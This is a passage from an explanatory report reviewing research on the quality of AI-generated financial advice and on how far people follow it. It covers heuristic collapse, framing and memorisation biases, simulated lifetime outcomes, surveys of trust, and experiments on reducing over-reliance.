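The concentration is 0.1 if ten details each carry a tenth of the weight (10 × 0.1²), and 1 if one detail carries all of it. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks it was 0.78, because the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, in which the model reduces a decision with many factors to a rule of thumb. Here the rule was roughly that clients who call themselves aggressive get stocks and those who call themselves conservative get bonds.

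| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in the stock allocation | The same, with web search | Weight in the bond allocation | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

The paper's main text reports that risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight in most models, but its detailed results show lower figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The problem is therefore smaller in these newer models, though one questionnaire answer still carried about half the weight in GPT-5.4's decisions about stocks and bonds.

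Fieberg and colleagues (2025), whom Ross and Lo cite, found the same pattern across more models but considered it broadly appropriate, because under standard portfolio theory investors who are more willing to bear risk should also hold more risky assets. Ross and Lo reply that people report their own risk tolerance unreliably, overestimating it when markets are rising and underestimating it after losses. They also distinguish the willingness to take risk from the capacity to take it. Someone who describes herself as an aggressive investor but needs the money for a house in two years is willing to take risk but has little capacity for it. US rules on suitable advice require an adviser to consider both.

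Relying heavily on one fact about a client can be reasonable. The models' use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal, and the product list included a college savings plan. Such a plan is of little use to someone who isn't saving for education, so a good adviser would also give that fact a lot of weight.

Web search improved diversification in all four models, but it also led three of them to give different clients more similar portfolios. The models almost never searched unless they had to. They used search for none of the clients when it was merely available, for 0.7% when the instructions encouraged it, and for 99.9% when the instructions required it. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore still give advice without checking current interest rates.

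The study covered only one company's models, all since superseded by newer ones from that company. The models could not ask the client questions, and the study had no human advisers for comparison. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Rumpf and colleagues that included human advisers and found AI models far more sensitive to risk preferences than either individuals or professional advisers. This supports Ross and Lo's finding but doesn't establish how much sensitivity is right.

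### Framing, pictures and the choice of risk

An AI model's choices may also change for reasons unrelated to the investment. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies questions that psychologists designed to reveal biases in people. The questions test both beliefs, such as how likely something is, and preferences, such as how much risk to accept for a given reward.

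In one pair of preference questions, a person first receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In the second question, the person instead receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 from the safe option and either $1,000 or $2,000 from the gamble, but the first describes the options as gains and the second describes them as losses.

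More advanced models did better on belief questions and worse on preference questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally, compared with two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. Telling a model to think like a rational investor only modestly reduced the biases. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between judging a risk and deciding whether to take it also appears in a newer experiment.

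*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. In each round, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad stock had a 25% chance. The model did not know which kind the stock was, but it could learn from the results over six rounds.

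The right choice follows from a short calculation. A good stock earns an average of 0.75 × $10 − 0.25 × $10 = $5, and a bad one loses an average of $5. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the expected payoff is:

$5 × p − $5 × (1 − p) = $10p − $5

The stock's average payoff is more than the bond's $3 only if p, the probability that the stock is good, is above 80%. If good and bad stocks are equally likely at the start, one $10 payoff raises p to 75%, which is not enough. A second raises it to 90%, so an investor who wants the highest average payoff should then switch to the stock.

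Before each choice, Zheng showed the models a picture and asked what past events it brought to mind. Some pictures were positive, such as a successful marriage proposal, and others negative, such as a team losing a match. Zheng told the models that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their estimates of the probability that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. They would have earned significantly more by acting on those estimates.

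The result held when Zheng replaced the words "stock" and "bond" with neutral labels, and when the models were instructed to base their choices on their latest probability estimates. However, when the probability question came directly after the picture, the pictures changed the stated probabilities as well. The estimates may therefore have stayed accurate in the main experiment partly because another step came between the picture and the probability question.

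The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models. The experiment also made the pictures unusually prominent by asking the model to describe the memories they evoked, which a person seeking advice would seldom do. However, people do mix financial questions with worries, hopes and family news. Zheng's results make it plausible that such material affects a recommendation, but they do not show by how much.

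Training on irrelevant text had a similar effect. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini further on either positive or negative restaurant reviews, then repeated the investment task. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones. Copies trained on positive and negative financial news chose it 59% and 34% of the time, respectively. Users have no way to know whether a provider's latest update has made its model more likely to recommend risky investments.

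### Forecasts of events the model has already read about

When a company or researcher claims that an AI model can forecast earnings or share prices, the evidence usually comes from past data. For a language model, such a test can measure memory instead of skill. Suppose the makers of a model train it on text written up to the end of 2025, and a tester then asks it to forecast a company's 2023 profit:

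1. The training text contains the company's 2022 accounts, but also news from early 2024 about how 2023 turned out.
2. Training adjusts the model to predict the text it reads, so the model may retain the fact that profit rose.
3. The tester supplies only the 2022 accounts and tells the model to answer as if it were still early 2023.
4. This instruction limits what is in the request, but it removes nothing that the model learned in training.
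5. The model answers that profit will rise, and the tester records a correct forecast.
6. When an investor asks about next year's profit, there is no outcome to remember, and only the model's real forecasting ability is left.

In a hypothetical example, a model has memorized the outcomes for 30% of companies and is right about 52% of the others, little better than a coin toss. It scores about 66% on past data (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 52%), but its accuracy on future results is only 52%. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the model's explanations can refer sensibly to margins and debt even when its forecasts come from memorized outcomes.

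In the best-known claim of this kind, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted whether companies' earnings would rise or fall more accurately than human analysts did. They removed company names and dates from the accounts to make it harder for the model to recall the actual results, although an unusual set of figures might still identify a company. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models have different training data, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

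A more reliable test uses outcomes from after training ended. Another option is invented data. Zheng, for example, had GPT write fictional news stories for the extra training, so that the models could not match them to real market events. Bini and colleagues asked models to predict the next values in artificial number series that followed a known rule. Smaller models overestimated how long each movement would last, as people do, but larger models came close to the correct forecast. So some AI models can forecast without relying on memory, at least when the numbers follow a simple, stable rule, which company profits do not.

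### Advice that would leave most people better off

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a test of broad financial decisions over a lifetime. Choukhmane and colleagues compared AI advice with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest. Under this theory, people should save while their income is high so they can keep spending steadily in retirement or after losing a job. They should also hold diversified investments and usually reduce the share in stocks as they age.

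The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice about spending, saving and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They simulated people's lives year by year, including pay rises, job losses, taxes and stock market changes. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the financial details with the simulated person's own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave advice, a second AI model turned that advice into amounts, and the simulated person followed it. The results determined how much money the person had the next year, when the process repeated.

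Following the advice would have moved most respondents closer to life-cycle theory. Many people in the survey had little saved at any age, but nearly everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30. Almost everyone in the simulation also invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds instead of individual stocks or cryptocurrency. They reduced the proportion they held in stocks after age 45. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model.

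The advice also covered matters that most people had not raised. In the results described by MIT Sloan, only 6% of people mentioned keeping money easily available, but 83% of the AI's replies did. Saving came up in 20% of requests and 76% of replies. These additions are compatible with the omissions in Saturn's test, because a reply can include a reminder to keep an emergency fund and still leave out the deadline or tax limit that a particular decision depends on. The simulation measured the direction of the advice and did not test whether it stated such rules correctly.

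The advice was weaker in its finer points. It relied on round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and led retired people to spend too little of their savings. It led people who lost a job to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It also did little to keep portfolios balanced. For example, if someone has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks double in value, stocks grow from 60% to 75% of the portfolio. A person who wanted to stay at 60% would need to sell some stocks, but the advice tended to leave the portfolio as it was. When the researchers wrote a more detailed request, the advice on spending improved, but the advice on rebalancing did not.

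The quality of the advice also varied with the user. Requests from men, from people with more financial knowledge and from people who had already used AI for financial guidance each led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests from their counterparts. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts the gap between women and men at nearly $60,000 by retirement. Men used words such as "portfolio" and "equity" more often, and the model responded with more aggressive advice.

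To find out how much of the gender difference came from the model, the researchers took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from what men and women wrote. The other third came from the label, since the model recommended more stocks for a request labeled as a man's than for the same request labeled as a woman's. Labels for race made almost no difference. More stocks mean more risk, so the larger average wealth does not prove that the men received better advice.

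Ross and Lo found that age has little influence, whereas the other model recommended a smaller share of stocks for older people. The study designs may explain the difference. Every client in Ross and Lo's study had a stated risk tolerance, which may have reduced the influence of other details, while people who wrote their own requests could leave their risk tolerance out. The studies also used different models.

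The comparison with people's actual behaviour matters because the alternatives have faults too. Choukhmane and colleagues cite evidence that human advisers are often expensive, sometimes have conflicts of interest and can give poor advice. A person with no savings plan may therefore gain from following the AI's general advice, even if a careful expert could improve on it. But the study assumes that people follow the advice every year and measures success in a simulated economy. It does not test recommendations of individual shares.

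### Which failures a reader could notice

Readers can notice some of these failures in the text, but usually only if they have something to compare it with. An invented rule looks like a real one, but a reader can look it up. An omission is harder to notice because the reader would need to know already that rent and council tax belong in an answer about debt. Out-of-date guidance is easier to spot if the answer gives a tax year, and Saturn's results suggest that such guidance is a small part of the problem.

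Heuristic collapse can be detected only by comparing the advice for different clients, or for the same client with one detail changed. Ross and Lo point out that a single answer does not reveal it, because the recommendation may be reasonable for that client and the explanation may mention all the client's details. In their study, when GPT-5.4 had searched the web, AI judges often rated its explanations as better tailored to the client, and rarely as worse, even though its portfolios for different clients had become more alike.

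In Zheng's experiment, an irrelevant picture could make a model's choice contradict its own probability estimate. If a model put the chance that the stock was good at 60% and still chose it, a reader could work out that the expected payoff was $1, compared with $3 from the bond. Ordinary advice seldom includes a probability, so the reader would have nothing to calculate. A reader also can't tell from a forecast whether its apparent track record came from memory, but can check whether the test period came before or after the model's training ended.

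## When do people act on AI financial analysis without checking it?

A wrong valuation or an unsuitable recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it. In surveys, most people say they know AI can be wrong and say they compare its advice with other information. In experiments, people usually shift their judgments partway towards AI advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

### What people say about trust and checking

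The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing.

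The FCA reports that 73% of respondents knew AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. But 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision only on an AI tool's output. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% understood the need to check sources and still thought relying only on AI was fine, because 86% and 38% add up to 24 points more than 100%.

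The two views may be compatible. Someone could open the links in an AI answer, find that they support it, and then base a decision on that answer alone. But checking the links tests only the facts that the AI took from its sources. It would not reveal a misread instruction or a wrong formula, which caused many of the errors in AI-built spreadsheets.

The wider population is more cautious. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. Only 16% used AI for a personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and 26% considered AI tools a reliable source of financial information or advice. While 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, only 16% trusted them not to give misleading information.

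Age explains part of the difference between the surveys. In the larger one, 37% of people aged 25 to 34 considered AI reliable on financial matters, compared with 12% of those aged 75 and over. The smaller survey also selected people interested in investing and asked a more general question about trust.

Yonder asked people who had used AI when choosing a financial product what they did next. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% said they compared the AI's advice with other information, and between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. For shares and funds, the figures were about 78% and 18%. People could choose more than one answer, so some of the 18% may have compared the advice with other information before following it. These figures therefore do not measure how many people followed the advice without checking it.

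The FCA research also classes 21% of consumers as "uncritical" users, who use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit when it does not know something or to avoid misleading them. Of this group, 63% consider AI reliable for financial information, compared with 27% of more sceptical regular users. They are also more willing to let AI manage money on its own within limits they have set (51% against 21%), which would leave them no chance to check each action beforehand.

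These surveys relied on people's own accounts of checking and did not observe them doing it. Someone who said "I compared it with other information" could have spent an evening reading a company's accounts or just asked a second chatbot a quick question. People can also act against their stated standards, as did the pilots who shut down an engine because of a fire message that they considered insufficient evidence.

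### How researchers measure the effect of advice

When the decision is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, introduced in the first section:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

The measure has limits, some of which *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) points out. It does not suit yes-or-no decisions. If a person's first answer already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave the case out, even though the advice may have made the person more confident.

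The weight also doesn't measure how the person reached the final answer. An investor who recalculates an AI valuation and finds it correct has a weight of 1, and so does an investor who copies the figure without reading the spreadsheet. A high weight is evidence of over-reliance only if the advice was wrong.

### A pension choice with two different AI recommendations

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension pot among 11 products. They were aged 35 to 55 and belonged to workplace pensions in which employees choose their own investments and bear the risk. They chose a portfolio after seeing each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility (how much its returns vary). They then saw an AI recommendation beside their own choice and could revise their portfolio. A bonus of up to 30,000 won, roughly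 $20, depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

The researchers had generated two recommendations in spring 2024 with OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Given the same product information, GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money into the five riskiest products, while GPT-4o put in 20%. Each model's advice also varied between attempts. The researchers asked each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o gave 16 times. Someone who asked either model once would therefore probably have received a different portfolio from the one the researchers used.

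Participants saw one of the two recommendations, chosen at random, and knew only that an AI system had produced it. 81% then changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change.

Some people might have changed their first choice anyway, so the researchers also compared the two groups. For example, if one recommendation puts 20% into shares and the other 80%, the advice differs by 60 percentage points. If two similar groups then average 38% and 60% in shares, their portfolios differ by 22 points, so about 37% of the difference in advice has passed through to their decisions. In the experiment, which used 11 products, the pass-through was also about 37%, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%.

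Which AI model produced the advice affected how much risk people took. The aggressive recommendation had an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher than the cautious one and volatility 6.3 points higher, and about 28% to 40% of these and similar differences appeared in people's final portfolios. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in expected return per unit of risk.

Half the participants also read a short explanation of the recommendation. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

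Some people resisted the advice because they misjudged their own portfolios. When Choi and colleagues asked participants to compare their first portfolio with the AI's, 27% said their own had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, but this was true for only 3%. These participants changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less in the direction of the advice. They were asked after they had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice.

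This experiment measures whether people followed a recommendation, not whether they relied on it too much. A cautious or an aggressive portfolio can be suitable, depending on the person, so neither recommendation was simply right or wrong.

### A banker's name on the advice

Yang and colleagues studied customers of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. The study's AI model predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay personal loans. The researchers had trained it on about a million past loans, and its predictions were right 73% of the time.

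The researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130, leaving out seven who gave the same answer for every loan. For each of ten real past loans, customers decided whether to invest or keep €100, once alone and once with advice. Twenty customers, chosen by lottery, were paid according to the real outcome of one of their decisions.

One group received advice from the AI alone. Another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. This advice was the most common judgement on each loan among 27 bankers who had assessed it after seeing the AI's risk ratings. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

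On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. It was 21 points for the riskier loans, but the researchers found no reliable difference for the safer ones. Customers followed the advice about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI.

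Seven of the ten recommendations were right whether or not a banker was involved. Customers still earned about 45% more with a banker, almost entirely on the riskier loans, because they followed the advice more often. The 45% is calculated from logarithms of the payoffs, which give heavy losses extra weight, so it does not mean that customers received 45% more euros on average.

Customers followed AI-only advice less often, and part of that gap was therefore under-reliance, which cost them money. But Yang and colleagues warn that the same preference for a banker could be expensive if the advice were usually wrong. A banker's involvement made people more likely to follow the advice without making the advice more accurate, so a human name on an AI analysis is not a reason to skip checking it.

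The main result is how often decisions matched the advice, including the three wrong recommendations and cases where customers already agreed with it. It does not show how often the advice led someone to make a mistake.

In a later online experiment, all 87 participants received identical advice and were told that it was right about 70% of the time. Their final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time when a banker had worked with the AI and 65% when the AI had worked alone. The difference in these raw percentages was in the same direction as in the bank, but it could be due to chance.

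### Do people follow unsound advice as closely?

The most direct evidence about bad advice comes from the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024). The commission, which regulates Ontario's investment markets, ran an online experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Across two waves, 7,771 Canadian adults decided how to divide an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed income such as bonds, and cash.

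Participants first answered three questions about their age, attitude to risk and when they would need the money. Their answers determined whether they were classified as growth, balanced or conservative investors. Most then received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. Some suggestions followed widely accepted principles for that type of investor, and others clearly broke them. For conservative investors, the sound suggestion was to put 20% into shares and the unsound one was to put in 75%.

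People stayed roughly twice as close to the sound suggestions as to the unsound ones. The commission's measure of deviation was 74% smaller for the sound suggestions. To calculate it, the commission squared the gap between the suggested and chosen percentage for each type of investment and added the results, which makes large gaps count much more than small ones. Halving every gap would therefore reduce the measure by 75%.

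Someone whose choice is close to the advice may not have followed it, because they might have chosen similarly anyway. In the first wave, people stayed closer to the unsound suggestions than to the sound ones, but the unsound suggestions recommended 20% in cash, which was about what people chose regardless of the advice. For the second wave, the commission changed the unsound suggestions and added a group that received no advice.

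The table shows estimates of how far the suggestions moved people. They come from applying the weight-of-advice formula to the average percentage in shares, using the choice of the group without advice as the first answer. The suggested percentages are in brackets.

| Type of investor | No advice | After sound advice | Weight | After unsound advice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 63% (80%) | 0.26 | 50% (15%) | 0.17 |
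| Balanced | 41% | 47% (60%) | 0.32 | 35% (20%) | 0.29 |
| Conservative | 35% | 28% (20%) | 0.47 | 45% (75%) | 0.25 |

Unsound advice moved every group in the wrong direction. Conservative investors who received it put 45% into shares, compared with 35% for those without advice. On $20,000, that is an extra $2,000 in shares, which could fall sharply before the investors need the money.

People gave the unsound advice less weight, but this does not prove that they recognised it as unsound. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people discount advice more when it is far from their own opinion, and most of the unsound suggestions were much further than the sound ones from what people chose without advice. For balanced investors, the sound and unsound suggestions were about equally far away (19 and 21 points), and people gave them nearly equal weight. This comparison is only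 suggestive, because it uses rounded averages for shares alone and the commission collected the data on sound advice about three months before the rest. But it fits work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), cited by Choi and colleagues, in which people gave an algorithm's forecast nearly the same weight regardless of how informative it was.

The source of the advice made little difference. People stayed slightly closer to suggestions from Alex with an AI tool than to those from Alex alone or the AI tool alone, but none of these differences met the commission's standard for statistical significance. The commission also found no sign that people were better or worse at resisting unsound advice when it came from an AI. The percentages in the table combine all three sources, so they do not measure the effect of unsound AI advice alone.

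Participants' trust was a poor guide to the quality of the suggestions. They reported fairly high trust in all of them, and the largest difference between any two groups was 2.8%. The Ontario Securities Commission experiment comes closest to measuring over-reliance because it compares advice that experts would accept with advice they would reject, and shows what people would have done without either.

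About a third of participants had used an AI application in the past year, and 29% of those, or about one in ten participants overall, had used it for financial information or advice. More than 90% of those who had used it for this purpose said they had relied on the results at least moderately when making financial decisions. The question did not cover whether they had checked the results first.

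### Can users tell a good AI adviser from a bad one?

In the Ontario experiment, people saw one short suggestion. A conversation gives users more chances to ask questions and notice problems, but it may not help them judge the adviser. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university in late 2024 and analysed results from 60. The AI advisers used Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that is far less capable than current leading ones.

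Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as someone who wants steady income from established companies. The AI asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four companies' shares one at a time. Participants then ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored how well each share suited the investor, which gave the researchers a standard for comparison.

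The score measures how closely a participant's ranking of the four shares matches the expert's, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). A ranking that differs from the expert's only in the order of two adjacent shares scores 0.8.

| Adviser | Average match with the expert |
|---|---|
| Did not know the investor's preferences | 0.11 |
| Used the preferences it had recorded | 0.31 |
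| The same, when it had recorded most preferences correctly | 0.48 |
| The same, when it had not | −0.23 |

Participants rated the first two advisers in the table similarly. Trust in the adviser's knowledge of the shares averaged 5.69 out of 7 for both. Ratings differed reliably on only one of the seven questions about the adviser. Participants said the adviser that used their preferences provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

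The researchers also compared an outgoing, agreeable adviser with a more reserved and careful one. Participants were more willing to use the outgoing adviser (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7), but their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26). Only 31 people took part in this comparison, so the difference in rankings could be due to chance.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser with the wrong preferences can steer people towards unsuitable shares. The negative score fits that explanation, but some participants confused basic terms, such as growth and value shares, when describing their preferences. The same confusion could have led them to rank the shares badly, whatever the adviser told them.

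The experiment measured the quality of people's decisions and their opinion of the adviser. It did not directly measure over-reliance, because it did not record how often people accepted a particular wrong statement. People investing their own money might also notice more easily when an adviser misunderstood what they wanted. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a helpful conversation as a check on the advice.

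### When investors discount AI forecasts

Some investors give a forecast less weight because AI was involved. In August 2024, researchers asked 1,800 US adults with investing experience to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over the next 12 months. The average prediction was 8.3%. Participants then read a forecast of 5% and could revise their own.

Participants all saw the same forecast, but were told it came from analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, from those analysts using AI, or from an advanced AI model. When the stated source involved AI, they found the forecast less credible and revised their own predictions less towards 5%. In a second experiment with 600 people, naming ChatGPT as the AI did not make participants more receptive. In a third, another 600 people read the forecast before learning its source, and found it less credible once they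 learned AI had produced it.

Goldman Sachs's reputation may explain part of the gap between its analysts and the AI model, which had no well-known name behind it. But reputation cannot explain why people also discounted forecasts from Goldman Sachs analysts who used AI. Not everyone showed this effect. Women and Democrats were more receptive to AI forecasts, and people who knew more about AI responded more to forecasts from analysts who used it.

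These experiments measure how much people followed the forecast. They do not show that people relied on it too little, because nobody could know at the time whether 5% was a better prediction than the participants' own.

### Why the results differ

These experiments asked people to make different decisions, usually with little or nothing of their own to lose.

| Experiment | Decision | What participants could gain or lose | What it measures |
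|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Divide a pension pot | Bonus of up to about $20 | Following |
| Yang and colleagues | Accept or reject ten loans | A chance to receive the outcome of one €100 decision | Following, and its effect on payoffs |
| Ontario Securities Commission | Divide $20,000 | Imaginary money | Response to sound and unsound advice, close to over-reliance |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Rank four shares | Fixed pay, in an assumed role | Quality of decisions and opinions of the adviser |
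| US forecast experiments | Predict a market return | €50 for the five closest predictions | Following |

The kind of decision affects how the results apply to a valuation. People can move part of the way towards a suggested portfolio, which limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. An investor deciding whether to buy a share can compromise only by buying fewer shares. Suppose a share costs $16, an investor thinks it is worth $14, an AI values it at $20, and she moves 37% of the way towards the AI's figure. Her estimate rises to $14 + 0.37 × $6 = $16.22. This is above the price, so she buys the share, even though she gave her own view more weight than the AI's.

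The effect of labelling advice as human or AI varied between studies. In the German experiment, people followed the advice more when a banker was involved, while in Ontario they followed the human and the AI about equally. A banker's opinion may have meant more to the German customers because they were in a bank branch, whereas the Ontario adviser was only a name on a screen. The German experiment also took place in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. But the date alone does not explain the conflict, since the US investors discounted AI forecasts in 2024. Credibility may depend on the task, and predicting the stock market is harder than suggesting a standard mix of shares and bonds.

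When larger sums are at stake, people might check more carefully because a mistake would cost more, or they might look for reassurance and follow whoever seems most trustworthy. The German result for riskier loans fits the second possibility, but none of these experiments put participants' own savings at risk.

People who have used AI tend to trust it more. In Yonder's survey, 57% of people who had used AI for their finances considered it a reliable source of financial information, more than twice the share in the whole population. This does not show that use creates trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. The experiments do not show this either, because participants made their decisions before they learned whether the advice had worked out. Investors might stop checking after months of apparently good AI advice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, or give up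 on AI after a first expensive mistake, but the experiments did not test either possibility.

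## Why are wrong answers accepted, and which changes to the output help?

Most people say they know that AI can be wrong, yet its bad advice still influences them. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this and tested changes to what an AI system shows its users. Nearly all of these tests were outside finance and used mazes, trivia, logic questions, meals and writing tasks. The exception is a set of experiments in which students and investors used an AI tool to read company earnings reports.

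### Checking takes effort

Checking a valuation can take an evening, while accepting it takes no time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, and chooses whichever seems to bring the most benefit for the effort.

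An invented example shows how this could work for an investor. She believes that an AI valuation has a 20% chance of being wrong, that a check would find half of such errors, and that acting on an error would cost her $600. The check is then worth:

0.2 × 0.5 × $600 = $60

If the check takes three hours and she values her time at $25 an hour, it costs her $75, so she skips it. If a clearer spreadsheet cuts the work to one hour, the check costs $25 and becomes worthwhile. But if she thinks the valuation has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the check is worth $15 to her, and she skips even the one-hour check.

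Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments outside finance, with 731 people. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, helped by an AI that suggested an exit and whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the route made no clear difference in either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve without help. When the researchers gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation.

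In another version, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the sample was small and the researchers had not set out a hypothesis in advance. In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance was also lower when a correct maze earned 50 cents rather than one cent. This suggests that people check more when more is at stake, although a 50-cent bonus is weak evidence of how they treat their savings.

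For a non-expert, a price target without a calculation is like the suggestion alone. The workbook that Claude Fable 5.1 filled with nested formulas is closer to the list of directions, because it shows the reasoning but takes too long to follow. A short, labelled calculation is closer to the drawn route. However, anyone can see a line cross a wall, whereas a non-expert can't see that a discount rate is unsuitable. Making a financial model easier to read therefore helps non-experts catch only the errors they could recognise without training.

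### Confident wording

The investor in the example decided whether to check based on how likely she thought an error was. The AI's wording can affect that estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that language models tend to write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and that citations, a neat structure and assertive phrasing make them sound like experts. Users may then mistake polish for reliability. The figures GPT-5.4 invented in BankerToolBench are an example from finance.

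Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. This match is called calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true, about 60% of those it makes with 60% confidence are true, and so on. Suppose three AI models each make 100 claims about a company, and 60 of each model's claims are true:

| Model | Stated confidence | Claims that are true | Calibrated? |
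|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all 100 | 60 | No |
| B | 60% for all 100 | 60 | Yes |
| C | 90% for 50 claims | 45 of 50 | Yes |
| | 30% for the other 50 | 15 of 50 | Yes |

Model A's stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Model B's matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. With model C, a reader who checked only the 50 doubtful claims would cover 35 of the 40 errors. So a model needs to be calibrated and also to separate its stronger claims from its weaker ones.

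*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether warnings and signs of uncertainty help people decide when to follow an AI. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice, so the results don't show how accurate GPT-4o was.

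A quarter of participants saw ordinary advice, and another quarter saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third group saw advice with highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence. The last group received the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the AI's.

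| Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to follow helpful advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. To measure how well people told good advice from bad, Bo and colleagues divided the percentage of good advice they followed by the percentage of bad advice they followed. A person who followed both equally often would score 1. People scored 1.17 with ordinary advice and 1.62 with the reminder, which was the only reliable improvement. None of the changes improved the score on the jar questions or made people's final answers more accurate on either task.

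The highlighting may have failed partly because it marked unlikely words instead of doubtful claims. A word turned red if the model had given it less than about a 37% chance of coming next. In a valuation, such highlighting might mark an unusual adjective because several other phrasings would do equally well, and leave a wrong debt figure unmarked because the model had given it a high probability.

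The reminder's success on the logic questions also may not carry over to longer use or other tasks. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears every time. A general warning did little to protect the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

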